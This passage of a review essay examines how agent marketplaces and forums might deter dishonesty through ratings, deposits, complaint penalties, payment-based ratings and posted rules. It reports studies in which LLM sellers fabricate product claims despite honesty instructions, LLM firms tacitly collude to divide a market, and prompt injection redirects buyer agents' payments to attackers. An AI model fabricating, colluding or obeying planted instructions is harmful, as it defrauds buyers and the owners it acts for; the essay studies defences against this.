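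The prompt changed several things at once, so the improvement may have come from the price ranges rather than from better use of the scores. Not all of the buyers' losses came from fraud. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer in this market, but its usual price runs up to $9,000, so a buyer could end up worse off even when the seller is honest.

Karten and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to spot fraudulent sellers when acting as a buyer. Its detection rate rose only slightly, from 88% to 92%.

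### How much weight agents give to ratings

Some shopping agents follow ratings closely. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models pairs of products in a simulated online shop. Each pair was of the same type, with similar prices and ratings no more than ten points apart on a 100-point scale. Fourteen of the models were 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it had the higher rating. Among 30 people who faced the same pairs, the effect was five percentage points and could have been due to chance.

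A large gap in ratings affected agents' choices little more than a small one, so Cherep and colleagues suspect that agents apply a simple rule, such as choosing the higher-rated product and comparing prices only if the ratings are equal. The two models with weak responses, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, mostly chose by the order the products appeared in.

Instructions can greatly change how much ratings influence an agent's choices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports a statistical model of an agent's purchases in which a rating 0.1 higher multiplied the odds of choosing a product by about 1.8. When the prompt told the agent to ignore position and put price first, the figure fell to about 1.2. An owner who asks for the cheapest option may therefore unintentionally lose most of the protection that ratings offer.

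The agents here faced different choices from the buyers who tolerated cheats, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. An agent comparing two similar products has the two ratings side by side and little else to go on. In TruthMarketTwin, a buyer could afford everything, so it didn't have to choose, and the customers of GPT-5.1 experts had no public score to compare. The used-car buyers had both a choice and a score, and they avoided most of the frauds. Agents seem to use ratings when a choice depends on them, and much less when a low price or a large budget makes buying look attractive anyway.

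Close attention to ratings also makes a false rating more valuable. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested a related trick in a market where agents bought meals and building work from other agents. The market had no rating system, so the dishonest businesses put invented praise into their own descriptions. Some claimed a Michelin listing or an industry award, while others claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted made-up reviews.

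The result depended strongly on the buyer's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of the manipulation, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the fake credentials and reviews. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid the dishonest businesses more when those businesses used either tactic. GPT-4o was also vulnerable, especially to prompt injection, which often redirected all of a vulnerable model's payments to the attacker.

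A stronger model can discount praise that a business writes about itself. It would have much more trouble with fake ratings in the platform's own score, because they look the same as real ones. An operator with many accounts could create fake ratings by buying from itself, and none of these experiments tested that.

Bansal and colleagues also found that timing could outweigh quality. When several identical businesses made offers, buyers accepted the first one 60–100% of the time, and the acceptance rate for the third was often close to zero. If agents behave the same way when ratings are visible, they may accept the first offer without comparing it with a later one from a well-rated seller. A platform could avoid this by collecting offers for a short period and showing them all at once.

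### What would show that ratings deter agents

The eBay finding that a good record attracts buyers partly holds for AI agents, since many shopping agents favour higher ratings even more strongly than people do. It is still unclear whether ratings make agent sellers more honest. TruthMarketTwin had no market without ratings for comparison, and its sellers lost no sales. *Agent Bazaar* fixed the fraudulent sellers' strategy in advance, so they couldn't have become honest.

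A better test would let sellers choose whether to cheat, give buyers too little money to buy everything, and hide the scores in half of the markets. If ratings work, sellers should cheat less where the scores are visible, at least until the last few rounds. Lei and colleagues plan a version with scarce demand. In their theory, fully rational buyers would assume every claim of high quality is false and refuse to act on it, which would leave only cheap goods on sale. But GPT-4o sellers were honest often enough that the market might not collapse in practice.

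A platform could remove low-scoring sellers from search results itself, rather than rely on buyers to use scores well. A bad record would then reduce sales whichever model the buyers run on. In *Agent Bazaar*, the deceiver would need new names more often. Since a new name there starts with a score of 0.8, well above the fraudulent sellers' average, the platform would also have to put newcomers at a disadvantage, through less visibility or a lower starting score.

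## Making dishonesty costly: deposits, penalties and payment networks

A bad rating costs a seller money only if buyers act on it, and agent buyers often don't. A platform can instead require sellers to put down a deposit that they lose if they lie, or change how ratings work so that lies hurt a seller more and fake support costs money.

The argument for charging people who lie predates AI agents. Van Alstyne (2022), in *Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem*, points out that inventing a lie takes less work than researching the truth, and that an author usually knows more about a claim's accuracy than the platform or the audience. Filters, fact-checks and warning labels leave the work of checking claims to platforms and audiences, who usually know less. He compares this to making the victims of pollution pay for the clean-up.

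### Deposits behind claims

A warrant is a deposit that a seller posts behind a claim and loses if the claim turns out to be false. Lei and colleagues tested warrants in a second version of TruthMarketTwin, their simulated shop. Sellers could attach a deposit of $8 to a product advertised as high quality, or $2 to one advertised as low quality. A buyer who received something worse than advertised could pay $1 to challenge the claim. The software knew each product's true quality, so it always judged correctly, and a successful challenger received the deposit. A seller's profit on each product was

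profit = price of the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − deposit (if a buyer successfully challenges)

An honest high-quality product earns 8 − 4 = $4. A low-quality product sold as high quality earns 8 − 2 = $6 if nobody challenges it, and 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2 if somebody does. If buyers challenge a share p of these warranted fakes, the average profit per fake is 6 − 8p, which drops below $4 once p exceeds one quarter. Buyers have good reason to challenge because it turns a $4 loss into a $3 gain.

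The threshold of one quarter comes from comparing one fake with one genuine product. But a seller's production budget covers either nine fakes or four genuine products. If deposits don't count against that budget, nine warranted fakes would earn 54 − 72p dollars, where p is the share that buyers challenge, while four genuine products would earn $16. The fakes would therefore earn less only if buyers challenged more than about 53% of them.

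Unlike ratings, deposits still deter dishonesty near the end of a market, because a departing seller can lose money the platform holds. A seller also can't get that money back by taking a new name.

### What warrants changed

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honestly labelled low-quality products sold | 95.2 | 83.0 |
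| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Fakes fell by 69%, from 13% of sales to 3%, and the number of high-quality products held up in the last rounds. An earlier experiment with human participants, *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025), also found that staked claims limited deceptive selling, in about 5,000 rounds of sales with 250 people. According to Lei and colleagues, the sellers in that market were language models and the buyers were people.

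It is much less clear that the threat of losing a deposit caused the drop in TruthMarketTwin. Judging by the published totals, no seller appears to have lost one. Fourteen fakes at $6 each make $84, exactly the profit that Lei and colleagues attribute to dishonest sales with warrants. Even one forfeited deposit would have lowered that figure. The buyers' total also matches a market with no successful challenges. Unless the totals leave out deposits and challenge fees, either sellers didn't warrant their fakes or buyers didn't challenge them.

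Warrants were voluntary, and products sold just as well without them. The sellers' prompt listed the profit on an unwarranted fake, which stayed at $6 whatever the buyer did. As Lei and colleagues acknowledge, a seller interested only in profit would have sold fakes without warrants every time. The warrants therefore gave sellers almost no financial reason to cheat less, but sellers still did. GPT-4o may have been responding to the prompt's many mentions of "Truth Warrants" and honest advertising, or it may have expected buyers to prefer warranted products. Testing a market with the same text and a $0 deposit would help to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the money.

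Most of the buyers' extra $709 came from the larger number of genuine high-quality products, which added about $594. The smaller number of fakes added $127, and there was a small loss on cheap goods. Sellers used about 92% of their production budgets with warrants, compared with 64% without them. Buyers bought everything in both markets, so sales must have risen because sellers made more. Lei and colleagues instead suggest that sales rose because buyers trusted the warrants.

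The researchers repeated the comparison with messaging and bad financial news.

| News | Fakes per run, ratings only | Fakes per run, with warrants | Change in buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | +11% |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | +7% |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 | +8% |

Lei and colleagues explain the exception by arguing that a price war cuts margins and makes honesty less attractive. But the platform fixed all prices in this market, so the news changed nobody's margin. With five runs per condition and standard deviations of about 7, the results can't show whether warrants helped during the price war. The gains for buyers were also much smaller than in the main experiment, where they almost doubled, partly because fakes were already rare in these runs.

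Warrants should work better if buyers refuse to buy unwarranted products advertised as high quality. Sellers then can't sell unwarranted fakes, and they lose $2 when a buyer challenges a warranted one. Honest sellers attach warrants because they expect their deposits back. Lei and colleagues show that no buyer or seller would gain by behaving differently. A platform that doubts its buyers' judgement could get much the same result by requiring a deposit for every claim of high quality.

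A compulsory deposit would shut out honest sellers with little cash. In TruthMarketTwin, a seller whose product costs $4 to make would have to set aside another $8 until the buyer was satisfied. The platform also needs someone who can establish the truth. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a marketplace where agents doing software work put up collateral and lose it for poor performance. They warn that agents and verifiers could collude to approve bad work. They suggest assigning verifiers at random and checking important jobs independently, but they haven't tested the proposal.

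### When sellers ignore instructions to be honest

Asking sellers to be honest is cheaper than holding their money. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this with four models writing listings for products from real brand catalogues: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each seller saw some of a product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, and could add claims of its own. Under competitive pressure, sellers with an instruction to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63–80%. (The paper describes this as a share of listings, but its formal definition counts the added claims that were false.)

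The researchers tried six wordings, including a polite request, a strict rule and a checklist. A warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty helped most. It lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 48% and 43% in one of the two competitive settings, while Llama and Gemma stayed at 72% and 81%.

However, the prompts that created the pressure contradicted the request for honesty. One told the seller that its "ONLY objective is to beat competitors on attractiveness", and the other told it to "ignore generic disclaimers". The experiment therefore shows which instruction the seller followed when the two conflicted, but it doesn't show that honesty instructions fail when nothing contradicts them. The conflict is realistic for a platform, since an owner may demand sales in the prompt while the platform's rules call for honesty.

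### A penalty based only on complaints

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty called CARP for platforms that can't check whether claims are true. Such a platform sees only complaints, and these are unreliable: some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. After each round, CARP lowers a seller's reputation by

P = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

- D is the seller's complaint rate in that round.
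- τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives. At or below it, max(0, D − τ) is zero and there is no penalty.
- r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, which buyers see as a number of stars.
- λ sets how much more severe the penalty becomes as reputation rises.
- c sets the overall strength.

Reputation also recovers by a fraction ρ of the distance to a perfect score each round, so

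new reputation = r + ρ(1 − r) − P

CARP does not penalise sellers for the ordinary level of complaints, because honest sellers get complaints too. Under a simpler rule that penalised every seller by c × D, honest sellers' reputations would settle below the maximum, at 1 − cD/ρ. For example, with c = 0.1, ρ = 0.02 and a complaint rate of 0.07, an honest seller would settle at 0.65, or 3.25 stars out of five. Raising c to deter liars would lower that seller's reputation further.

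The penalty rises with reputation because buyers scrutinise a trusted seller's claims less closely. If they complain less often about the same lie, a flat penalty gives the most trusted sellers a discount on lying. Yang and colleagues use λ = 3.6, which assumes that misled customers of the least trusted seller complain 4.6 times as often as those of the most trusted. They set τ at 0.075. Here is what the two rules would charge with c = 0.1, chosen only for illustration:

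| Seller | Reputation | Complaint rate | Flat penalty | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Dishonest, poorly rated | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Dishonest, highly rated | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.053 |

In simulated markets of 30 sellers, CARP gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty, 96% under each of three established rating methods, and 89% under CARP without its forgiven band.

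In this simulation, though, a formula reduced a seller's sales when its reputation fell. Real agent buyers may ignore the drop, so the platform itself would probably have to reduce the seller's visibility.

### The note that changed sellers' behaviour

CARP protected buyers partly by moving sales away from dishonest sellers, but Yang and colleagues found that the penalty alone did little to stop those sellers from lying. Their behaviour changed with SPARC, a short note added to a seller's prompt after a round in which its reputation had fallen. The note said that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and told the seller to reverse the change, without mentioning honesty or saying which claim to remove.

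The researchers compared four groups:

| Group | Penalty for complaints | Added note |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | None | Neutral note about wording and workflow |
| C | CARP | Neutral note about wording and workflow |
| D | CARP | SPARC |

Groups A and B were controls in which the seller's reputation stayed high whatever it claimed. The neutral notes in B and C arrived in the same rounds as the SPARC notes in D. Sellers fabricated about equally often in A, B and C. Fabrication was lower in group D than in group B, by 57 and 62 percentage points with the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points with the two closed models.

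These figures come from a version in which the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run. In that version, Gemma's fabrication rate settled at 16% and Llama's at 20%. When the note appeared only after a drop in reputation, sellers removed the false claims, waited for their reputation to recover and then started fabricating again.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, because they lied when there was no penalty and held back when lying reduced their sales. But sellers in group C also lost reputation and sales, and their behaviour hardly changed. Sellers in group D also received a message blaming their last change and instructing them to undo it. Since sellers mostly added claims, following that instruction would often remove false ones, whether or not the model was acting out of self-interest.

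A fifth group could test this by giving sellers the SPARC note when their reputation hadn't fallen. If they also removed claims, they would be following the note more than protecting their income. Either way, a platform could use the result by sending sellers a specific message about what they changed before their rating dropped, instead of relying on them to work it out from the rating. An owner could filter out such messages, but would have little reason to if they help to restore sales.

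Explaining the rule in general terms worked less well than SPARC. When the prompt stated in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, models often gave this as their reasoning, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50%. With SPARC, the rate fell to 6–31%.

### Where the complaint penalty breaks down

CARP needs no record of which claims are true, but it needs some assumptions. The platform can estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers who draw the fewest complaints, as long as enough of them are nearly honest. It can't estimate λ from complaints, because it never learns which buyers were misled and kept quiet. Yang and colleagues take λ from a model and leave measuring it with audits to future work.

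The forgiven band also favours trusted sellers in a way that λ can't correct. If q is the chance that a misled buyer complains and e is the rate of mistaken complaints, the share of buyers a seller can mislead without any penalty is

(τ − e) / (q − e)

With e = 0.05 and τ = 0.075, an unknown seller can mislead about 3% of its buyers without penalty if 80% of those misled complain. If misled buyers complain 4.6 times less often about a top-rated seller, that seller can mislead about 20% without penalty. Raising λ doesn't change these shares, because λ multiplies zero inside the band.

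When the researchers told models to exploit the band, the models misjudged it, fabricated 47–77% of the claims they added, and lost reputation. All four models are much less capable than current ones, which may judge the band's limit more accurately.

Fake complaints are a more serious problem. If a rival uses many accounts to push an honest seller's complaint rate from 0.05 to 0.20, CARP charges that seller as if it had lied. The best-rated sellers lose the most, because the penalty rises with reputation. Yang and colleagues generated complaints from a formula, so they didn't test false reports by competitors. They also left collusion between sellers to later work. Accepting complaints only from accounts that bought the product would help, because each false complaint would then cost at least the price of a purchase.

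### Ratings built from payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also uses purchases to make faking expensive, but it does so to rate providers. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC. Agents mostly use USDC to pay for services through a system called x402. The researchers collected 66 million of these payments, made over 157 days in 2026 and worth $6.1 million in total. The median payment was one cent.

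Anduin rates an unfamiliar provider by looking at what other customers of a buyer's existing providers have paid it. Suppose the blockchain, the public record of payments, shows the following:

| Payer | Paid to weather service | Paid to map service |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | $4 | nothing yet |
| Agent A | $8 | $8 |
| Agent B | $1 | $1 |

Each payment is like a pipe whose width is the amount paid. The pipes run from the buyer to the weather service, then to agents A and B, and from them to the map service. The maximum flow is the most that could pass from the buyer to the map service. Here it is $4, because everything must first go through the buyer's $4 pipe to the weather service.

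That score is safe but not very informative, because many providers reach the same maximum. It produced ties for 78% of the buyers in the test. Ramji and colleagues tried two variations. One calculates the flow through each agent separately and adds the results, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The other, the amplified rating, widens the buyer's pipe according to the number of agents that have paid both services. With two such agents, the pipe becomes $8 wide, so the map service scores 8.

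Suppose a scammer sets up a fake map service and registers 1,000 accounts. The accounts can pay the fake service a million dollars by circulating the same money, and the scammer loses only the transaction fees. But these accounts are linked to the buyer only if they have also paid the weather service, and the scammer doesn't get that money back. If they pay the weather service $3 in total, no more than $3 can flow through them to the fake map service. To match the real map service's score of 8, the scammer must spend at least $8, whether through one account or 1,000. The proof uses a standard theorem that the flow through a network can never exceed the total width of any set of pipes that separates its two ends.

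This gets around the Sybil problem without identifying anyone, because extra accounts add nothing unless real money comes with them.

### What manipulation would cost

The researchers tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid a provider that was new to them. The amplified rating's top-ranked provider was the one they chose in 22.8% of cases, compared with 23.2% for collaborative filtering, the standard similarity rule, and 3.7% for ranking providers by their number of customers. Collaborative filtering counts how many customers of a buyer's existing providers have also paid the candidate provider, so a one-cent payment counts as much as a large one.

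Anduin was therefore about as accurate as the standard rule and much harder to manipulate:

| Attacker's goal | Those buyers' total spending | Cost under similarity rule | Cost under amplified rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 buyers | $41,331 | $358 | $8,259 |
| First place for the 79 biggest spenders | $37,566 | $53 | $5,490 |
| First place for the biggest spender | $12,612 | $1.86 | $291 |
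| Top 25 for all 813 buyers | $41,331 | $50 | $554 |

Ranking first for every buyer costs about 23 times as much as under the similarity rule, and 20% of what those buyers spent in 90 days. Ranking first for the biggest spender alone costs only 2.3% of that buyer's spending. A place in every buyer's top 25 costs 1.3% of the buyers' total spending, and may be enough if agents read past the first result.

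A fifth of the buyers' spending is a strong deterrent to someone selling bad data for profit, but it comes to only about $10 per buyer, and an attacker may want something worth far more than the payment. For example, a fake provider that plants instructions in its replies might steal a key to an expensive service or the contents of an owner's email.

These costs also include the full amount paid to honest providers, even though the attacker receives a service in return. An attacker who needs weather data anyway, or can resell it, has a lower net cost than the table suggests.

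A more basic weakness is that a payment doesn't show that the buyer was satisfied. Fraud victims have paid too, so early victims can raise a dishonest provider's score with other buyers. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. Once a buyer has paid a scammer's service, the scammer can circulate money between that service and other accounts to promote the next service, at a cost of little more than fees. Counting the days on which an agent paid a provider may help, since a cheated customer is less likely to return. This version was slightly more accurate, placing the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers, but Ramji and colleagues didn't estimate how much it would cost to manipulate.

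Anduin offers little to newcomers, because a buyer without past payments gets no ratings and a new provider stays unrated until a connected customer pays it. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, only 3,656 made another payment in the next 30 days, and the 813 test buyers are a small part of that group. The results therefore describe unusually active customers.

### What each design needs

| Design | What it depends on | Who has difficulty taking part | How a cheat could get round it |
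|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants | someone who can check the claim | honest sellers without spare cash | make claims without a warrant, or bribe the checker |
| CARP | honest complaints, and sales that follow reputation | honest sellers whose rivals file false complaints | stay within the forgiven band |
| Anduin | a history of real payments | new buyers and new providers | buy from trusted providers, or use victims' payments |

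Deposits could be combined with track records. Chishti and colleagues suggest asking agents with little proven experience in a type of work for a larger deposit, and those with a good record for a standard one. The larger deposit could then serve as the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe for newcomers, who would put up money instead of waiting. The deposit deters abuse only if it is larger than what a cheat could gain.

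### Could deposits work on a forum?

*Truth Warrants* (Nichols, 2025) tested warrants with human users in a setting close to a forum. In the first experiment, 1,490 social media users decided which news headlines to share. They earned five cents for sharing an interesting headline and lost five for sharing a boring one, whether or not it was true. One group could also warrant a headline, which earned them ten cents if it was true and cost them ten if it was false. Another group could label headlines as true with no money at stake.

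| Compared with ordinary sharing | True headlines shared | False headlines shared |
|---|---|---|
| Free label | +10.5 points | no clear change |
| Warrant with money at stake | +24.3 points | −8.2 points |

TruthMarketTwin lacks this comparison, which suggests that the money matters to people as well as the wording. Even without a warrant, people in the warrant group shared fewer false but interesting headlines, although each one still earned them five cents. But the experiment paid a bonus for true claims, whereas an ordinary warrant only returns the deposit, so the bonus may explain much of the increase in true headlines.

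Nichols also knew in advance which headlines were true, but on a real forum somebody would have to decide. He suggests randomly chosen juries of users but didn't test them. Agents might make poor jurors, since their votes can follow a visible majority and one operator could control several jurors. The R Street Institute's *Free-Market Solutions to Misinformation and Disinformation on Social Networks* notes another limit, which is that opinions can't carry a warrant because nobody can prove them false. Much of the manipulation on Moltbook was philosophy or appeals to fear, which a deposit wouldn't apply to. A planted command isn't true or false either, though a forum could require posters to warrant that their text contains no instructions to other agents.

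The size of the deposit is another difficulty. If a false post brings its author a gain G and the forum catches a share p of such posts, the deposit must be larger than G/p to deter them. If a stolen key is worth $200 and the forum catches half of such posts, the deposit must exceed $400, which few honest posters would risk on a comment. Nichols proposes scaling the deposit with audience size, so that casual posts would stay cheap. Moltbook agents would still need access to money, which would give attackers something else to steal. Karma would be a safer stake for owners, but Moltbook's karma totals are too unreliable to serve as deposits.

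CARP and Anduin would transfer even less easily. CARP could use reports or downvotes in place of buyers' complaints, but agents on Moltbook almost never downvote. When misled readers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, the penalty falls almost equally on liars and honest posters. Anduin could treat votes or replies as links between accounts, but these are free to create, so it could no longer guarantee that fake support requires spending.

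Deposits look most promising for the skills that agents download and install. A reviewer can run a skill in isolation and check whether it contacts an unknown server or copies private files, which is much easier than judging an argument. Publishers also release skills far less often than agents post comments, so platforms could more easily ask for a deposit large enough to deter dishonesty.

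## Written rules and correction by other agents

Where deposits are impractical, as for most forum posts, a platform can publish rules and rely on participants to object when somebody breaks them. Human forums depend heavily on both, and Moltbook copied the tools for them, including downvotes and a rules file.

### What a posted notice does to people

In 2016, Reddit's science forum, r/science, had about 13 million subscribers and 1,200 volunteer moderators. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment on 2,190 of the forum's discussions over 29 days. Matias pinned a notice with the rules to the top of some discussions, chosen at random. The moderators changed their own display to hide the notices so that they wouldn't influence which comments the moderators removed.

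Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. The notice raised this by about eight percentage points, and newcomers wrote 70% more comments on average. For every 100 newcomer comments in a discussion without the notice, about 48 broke a rule. A discussion with the notice would have had 170 newcomer comments, about 66 of which would have broken a rule. So moderators probably had more comments to remove, as Matias acknowledges, even though a smaller share broke the rules.

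*Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* explains both effects through people's beliefs about what a group finds acceptable. Visible rules may reassure people who would otherwise stay away for fear of harassment, and may also restrain those who do take part. The software recorded only people who commented, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from different people joining in.

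Besides listing rules, the notice said there were 1,200 moderators and warned that they would remove jokes, abuse and off-topic comments, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. Newcomers had reason to believe the warning, because moderators had removed about half of all newcomer comments the month before. Moderators kept removing comments in both groups of discussions, so the experiment measured the effect of announcing rules that they already enforced.

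Appeals to good behaviour can achieve much less. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested seven messages, including appeals to social norms, empathy and reputation, on 4,081 people entering a simulated social media feed. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts.

### How agents respond to attacks

Zhang and colleagues used a pattern matcher to flag posts on Moltbook as attacks and looked at how agents responded to them. Agents were defensive in 7.5% of responses, for instance warning others or reporting the post. They complied in 4.9% and discussed the attack as philosophy in 17.0%. About 70% of responses did none of these.

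Attack posts drew an average of eight comments, of which about 0.6 were defensive and 0.4 compliant. A few posts attracted thousands of comments, so many attack posts probably got no warning. But the experiment with planted posts suggested that even one warning may help later readers.

Zhang and colleagues see the 17% as a weakness. They think the training that makes agents thoughtful also leads them to treat an attack as an interesting topic. But the figure needs to be compared with ordinary posts, because agents often philosophise on Moltbook anyway. In the same data, 29.2% of posts used terms such as "consciousness" or "autonomy". Some of the flagged posts were philosophical essays, so it was natural for agents to discuss their arguments, and an agent can discuss an argument without acting on it. The 4.9% is also hard to interpret, since an agent that writes "done" under a post may not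 have done anything.

### Complaints about token spam

Feng and colleagues found agents objecting to the token-minting commands that flooded Moltbook in February. They studied 160 communities that had at least 100 posts each and weren't about cryptocurrency, and found minting commands in 47 of them. They then collected 886 posts in which agents discussed the minting in ordinary language, and classed 305 (34%) as complaints. One agent wrote that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the commands.

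Among communities that discussed the minting, 21 of the 30 with minting commands produced a complaint, as did 30 of the 60 without any. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents enforce norms even across community boundaries. These percentages leave out the communities that never mentioned the minting. Including them gives lower rates:

| Communities | Total | Discussed the minting | Complained | Share that complained |
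|---|---|---|---|---|
| With minting commands | 47 | 30 | 21 | 45% |
| Without minting commands | 113 | 60 | 30 | 27% |

The data contained about 597,000 minting posts, roughly 2,000 for every complaint, and the study didn't test whether complaints reduced the spam. Complaints could hardly have influenced a script that never reads replies. An agent in an unaffected community may also have complained because its own feed mixed posts from many communities, rather than to enforce another community's rules.

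The study's broader evidence for norms is weaker. The researchers grouped similar posts, and a language model judged that 406 of the 861 groups showed a clear community norm. Some of those 406 consisted almost entirely of minting commands, so the model was evidently detecting repetition. A script can produce the same post thousands of times without anyone in the community thinking that members ought to post it.

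### Warnings under posts that give instructions

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, asked whether agents are more cautious about posts that urge them to do something. They counted words and phrases such as "run", "must" and "how to" in 39,026 posts, and classed the 18.4% with at least one as action-inducing. They then searched 5,712 comments for signs of endorsement ("good idea"), norm enforcement ("unsafe", "don't do this") or insults.

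Most comments showed none of these, and endorsement was more common than enforcement overall. Enforcement made up a larger share of comments under action-inducing posts than under other posts, while endorsement made up a slightly smaller share. Manik and Wang call the difference in enforcement significant but don't describe a statistical test.

The method doesn't distinguish dangerous instructions from harmless ones, so it counts a post on how to format a table as action-inducing. It can also count agreement as enforcement. Suppose one agent posts that agents must never install unsigned skills, and another replies, "Right, that's unsafe." Because the post contains "must" and the reply contains "unsafe", the method counts the reply as enforcing a norm against the post, even though the reply agrees with it. Security advice tends to contain both kinds of words, which could produce at least part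 of the reported difference.

### Why agents warn but don't downvote

Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Posts received 19,340 downvotes, or 0.6% of all votes on posts, whereas downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit. The researchers report no evidence that agents enforce community norms, which seems to contradict the other three studies.

The studies measured different reactions and divided them by different totals:

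| Study | Reaction | Measured against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | defensive comments | responses to posts flagged as attacks | 7.5% |
| Feng and colleagues | complaints | posts that discuss token minting | 34% |
| Manik and Wang | comments with words of warning | comments on posts that urge action | more than under other posts |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | downvotes | all comments | 0.016% |

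A figure for all comments will be much lower than one for responses to attacks, since agents have nothing to object to in most comments. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even one downvote for every 100 comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues classified as malicious would have added up to more downvotes than they found.

The rest probably comes from Moltbook's checklist, which prompted agents to comment and later to upvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues mention no step for downvoting. The instruction files advised agents to correct wrong posts, but this wasn't a step in the checklist. An agent that disliked a post was therefore already prompted to comment, but would have had to think of downvoting on its own. Language models are also trained to be polite, which may have discouraged downvoting too.

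Zerhoudi and colleagues also ran a classifier that looked for disagreement between comments and the messages they answered, and it found conflict in only 0.01% of cases. They had not built it to recognise warnings, so it may not count a comment such as "don't run this" as disagreement. The figure is also far below that of Feng and colleagues, who found that 3.6% of comments were openly hostile even under posts that were not.

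Agents gave 218 downvotes to the ten accounts with the most harmful content, and 165 of those went to one account. The researchers had labelled almost all of that account's output harmful, but it still had 5,933 upvotes. Another account with a nearly equally bad record received no downvotes.

A downvote can push a post down the feed so that fewer agents see it, while a warning comment leaves the post where it is and helps only agents that open the thread. Moltbook could add a downvoting or reporting step to its checklist, but it would have to secure the voting system first, because an attacker could also use downvotes or reports to bury honest warnings.

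### A written ban and enforced rules in the same market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written rule with an enforced one directly. Two agents ran competing firms that both made products A and B. In each round, they chose how much of each to produce, up to 100 units in total. They saw the results of earlier rounds and could keep notes, but couldn't send each other messages. The price of each product fell as the firms made more of it:

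price = α − Q / β

Q is the two firms' combined output, α is the price at which nobody buys, and β determines how quickly the price falls as Q rises. Firms in such a market can collude without talking if each gradually leaves one product to the other, so that each has a monopoly on one product.

The experiment repeats an earlier one with α = 100 and β = 2. One firm could make A for $40 and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. With these values, the standard formulas give the following:

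| | Each firm's output | Price | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete | 46.7 of its cheaper product, 26.7 of the other | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Firms divide the market | 60 of its cheaper product | $70.00 | $1,800 |

Dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 per round, and customers pay more.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, firms had no rules. In the second, every prompt banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. The prompts also warned that somebody might be monitoring the firms' decisions, but nothing happened to firms that ignored the ban.

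In the third condition, software monitored the firms' output and applied penalties. A first offence led to a warning. Repeated offences led to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, and finally to a suspension. Firms that resumed competing could recover their standing. Each firm also received a notice every round with its status and advice on how to improve it.

As with deposits, whether a fine deters a firm depends on both its size and the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 35% on $1,800 is $630, so the firm would have to pay it after at least 56% of collusive rounds for it to cancel the extra $356. With a fine of 100%, that share would fall to 20%.

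To measure collusion, the researchers calculated how much each firm specialised in one product and how much one firm dominated each product. They compared both with the levels expected under competition and combined them into a score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe collusion). Each condition had 90 runs, in which GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against themselves and one another.

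| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, but the ban had inconsistent effects. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Each of these averages comes from only 15 runs, so either change could be due to chance.

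The results leave open whether a written ban has an effect. With 90 runs per condition, the true change in severe collusion could be anything from a drop of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 9. An improvement of eight points, like the one on r/science, is within that range. The ban also came with conflicting instructions, much like the honesty requests to sellers under competitive pressure. The prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit, and the ban itself included one for each firm to set output to maximise its own profit.

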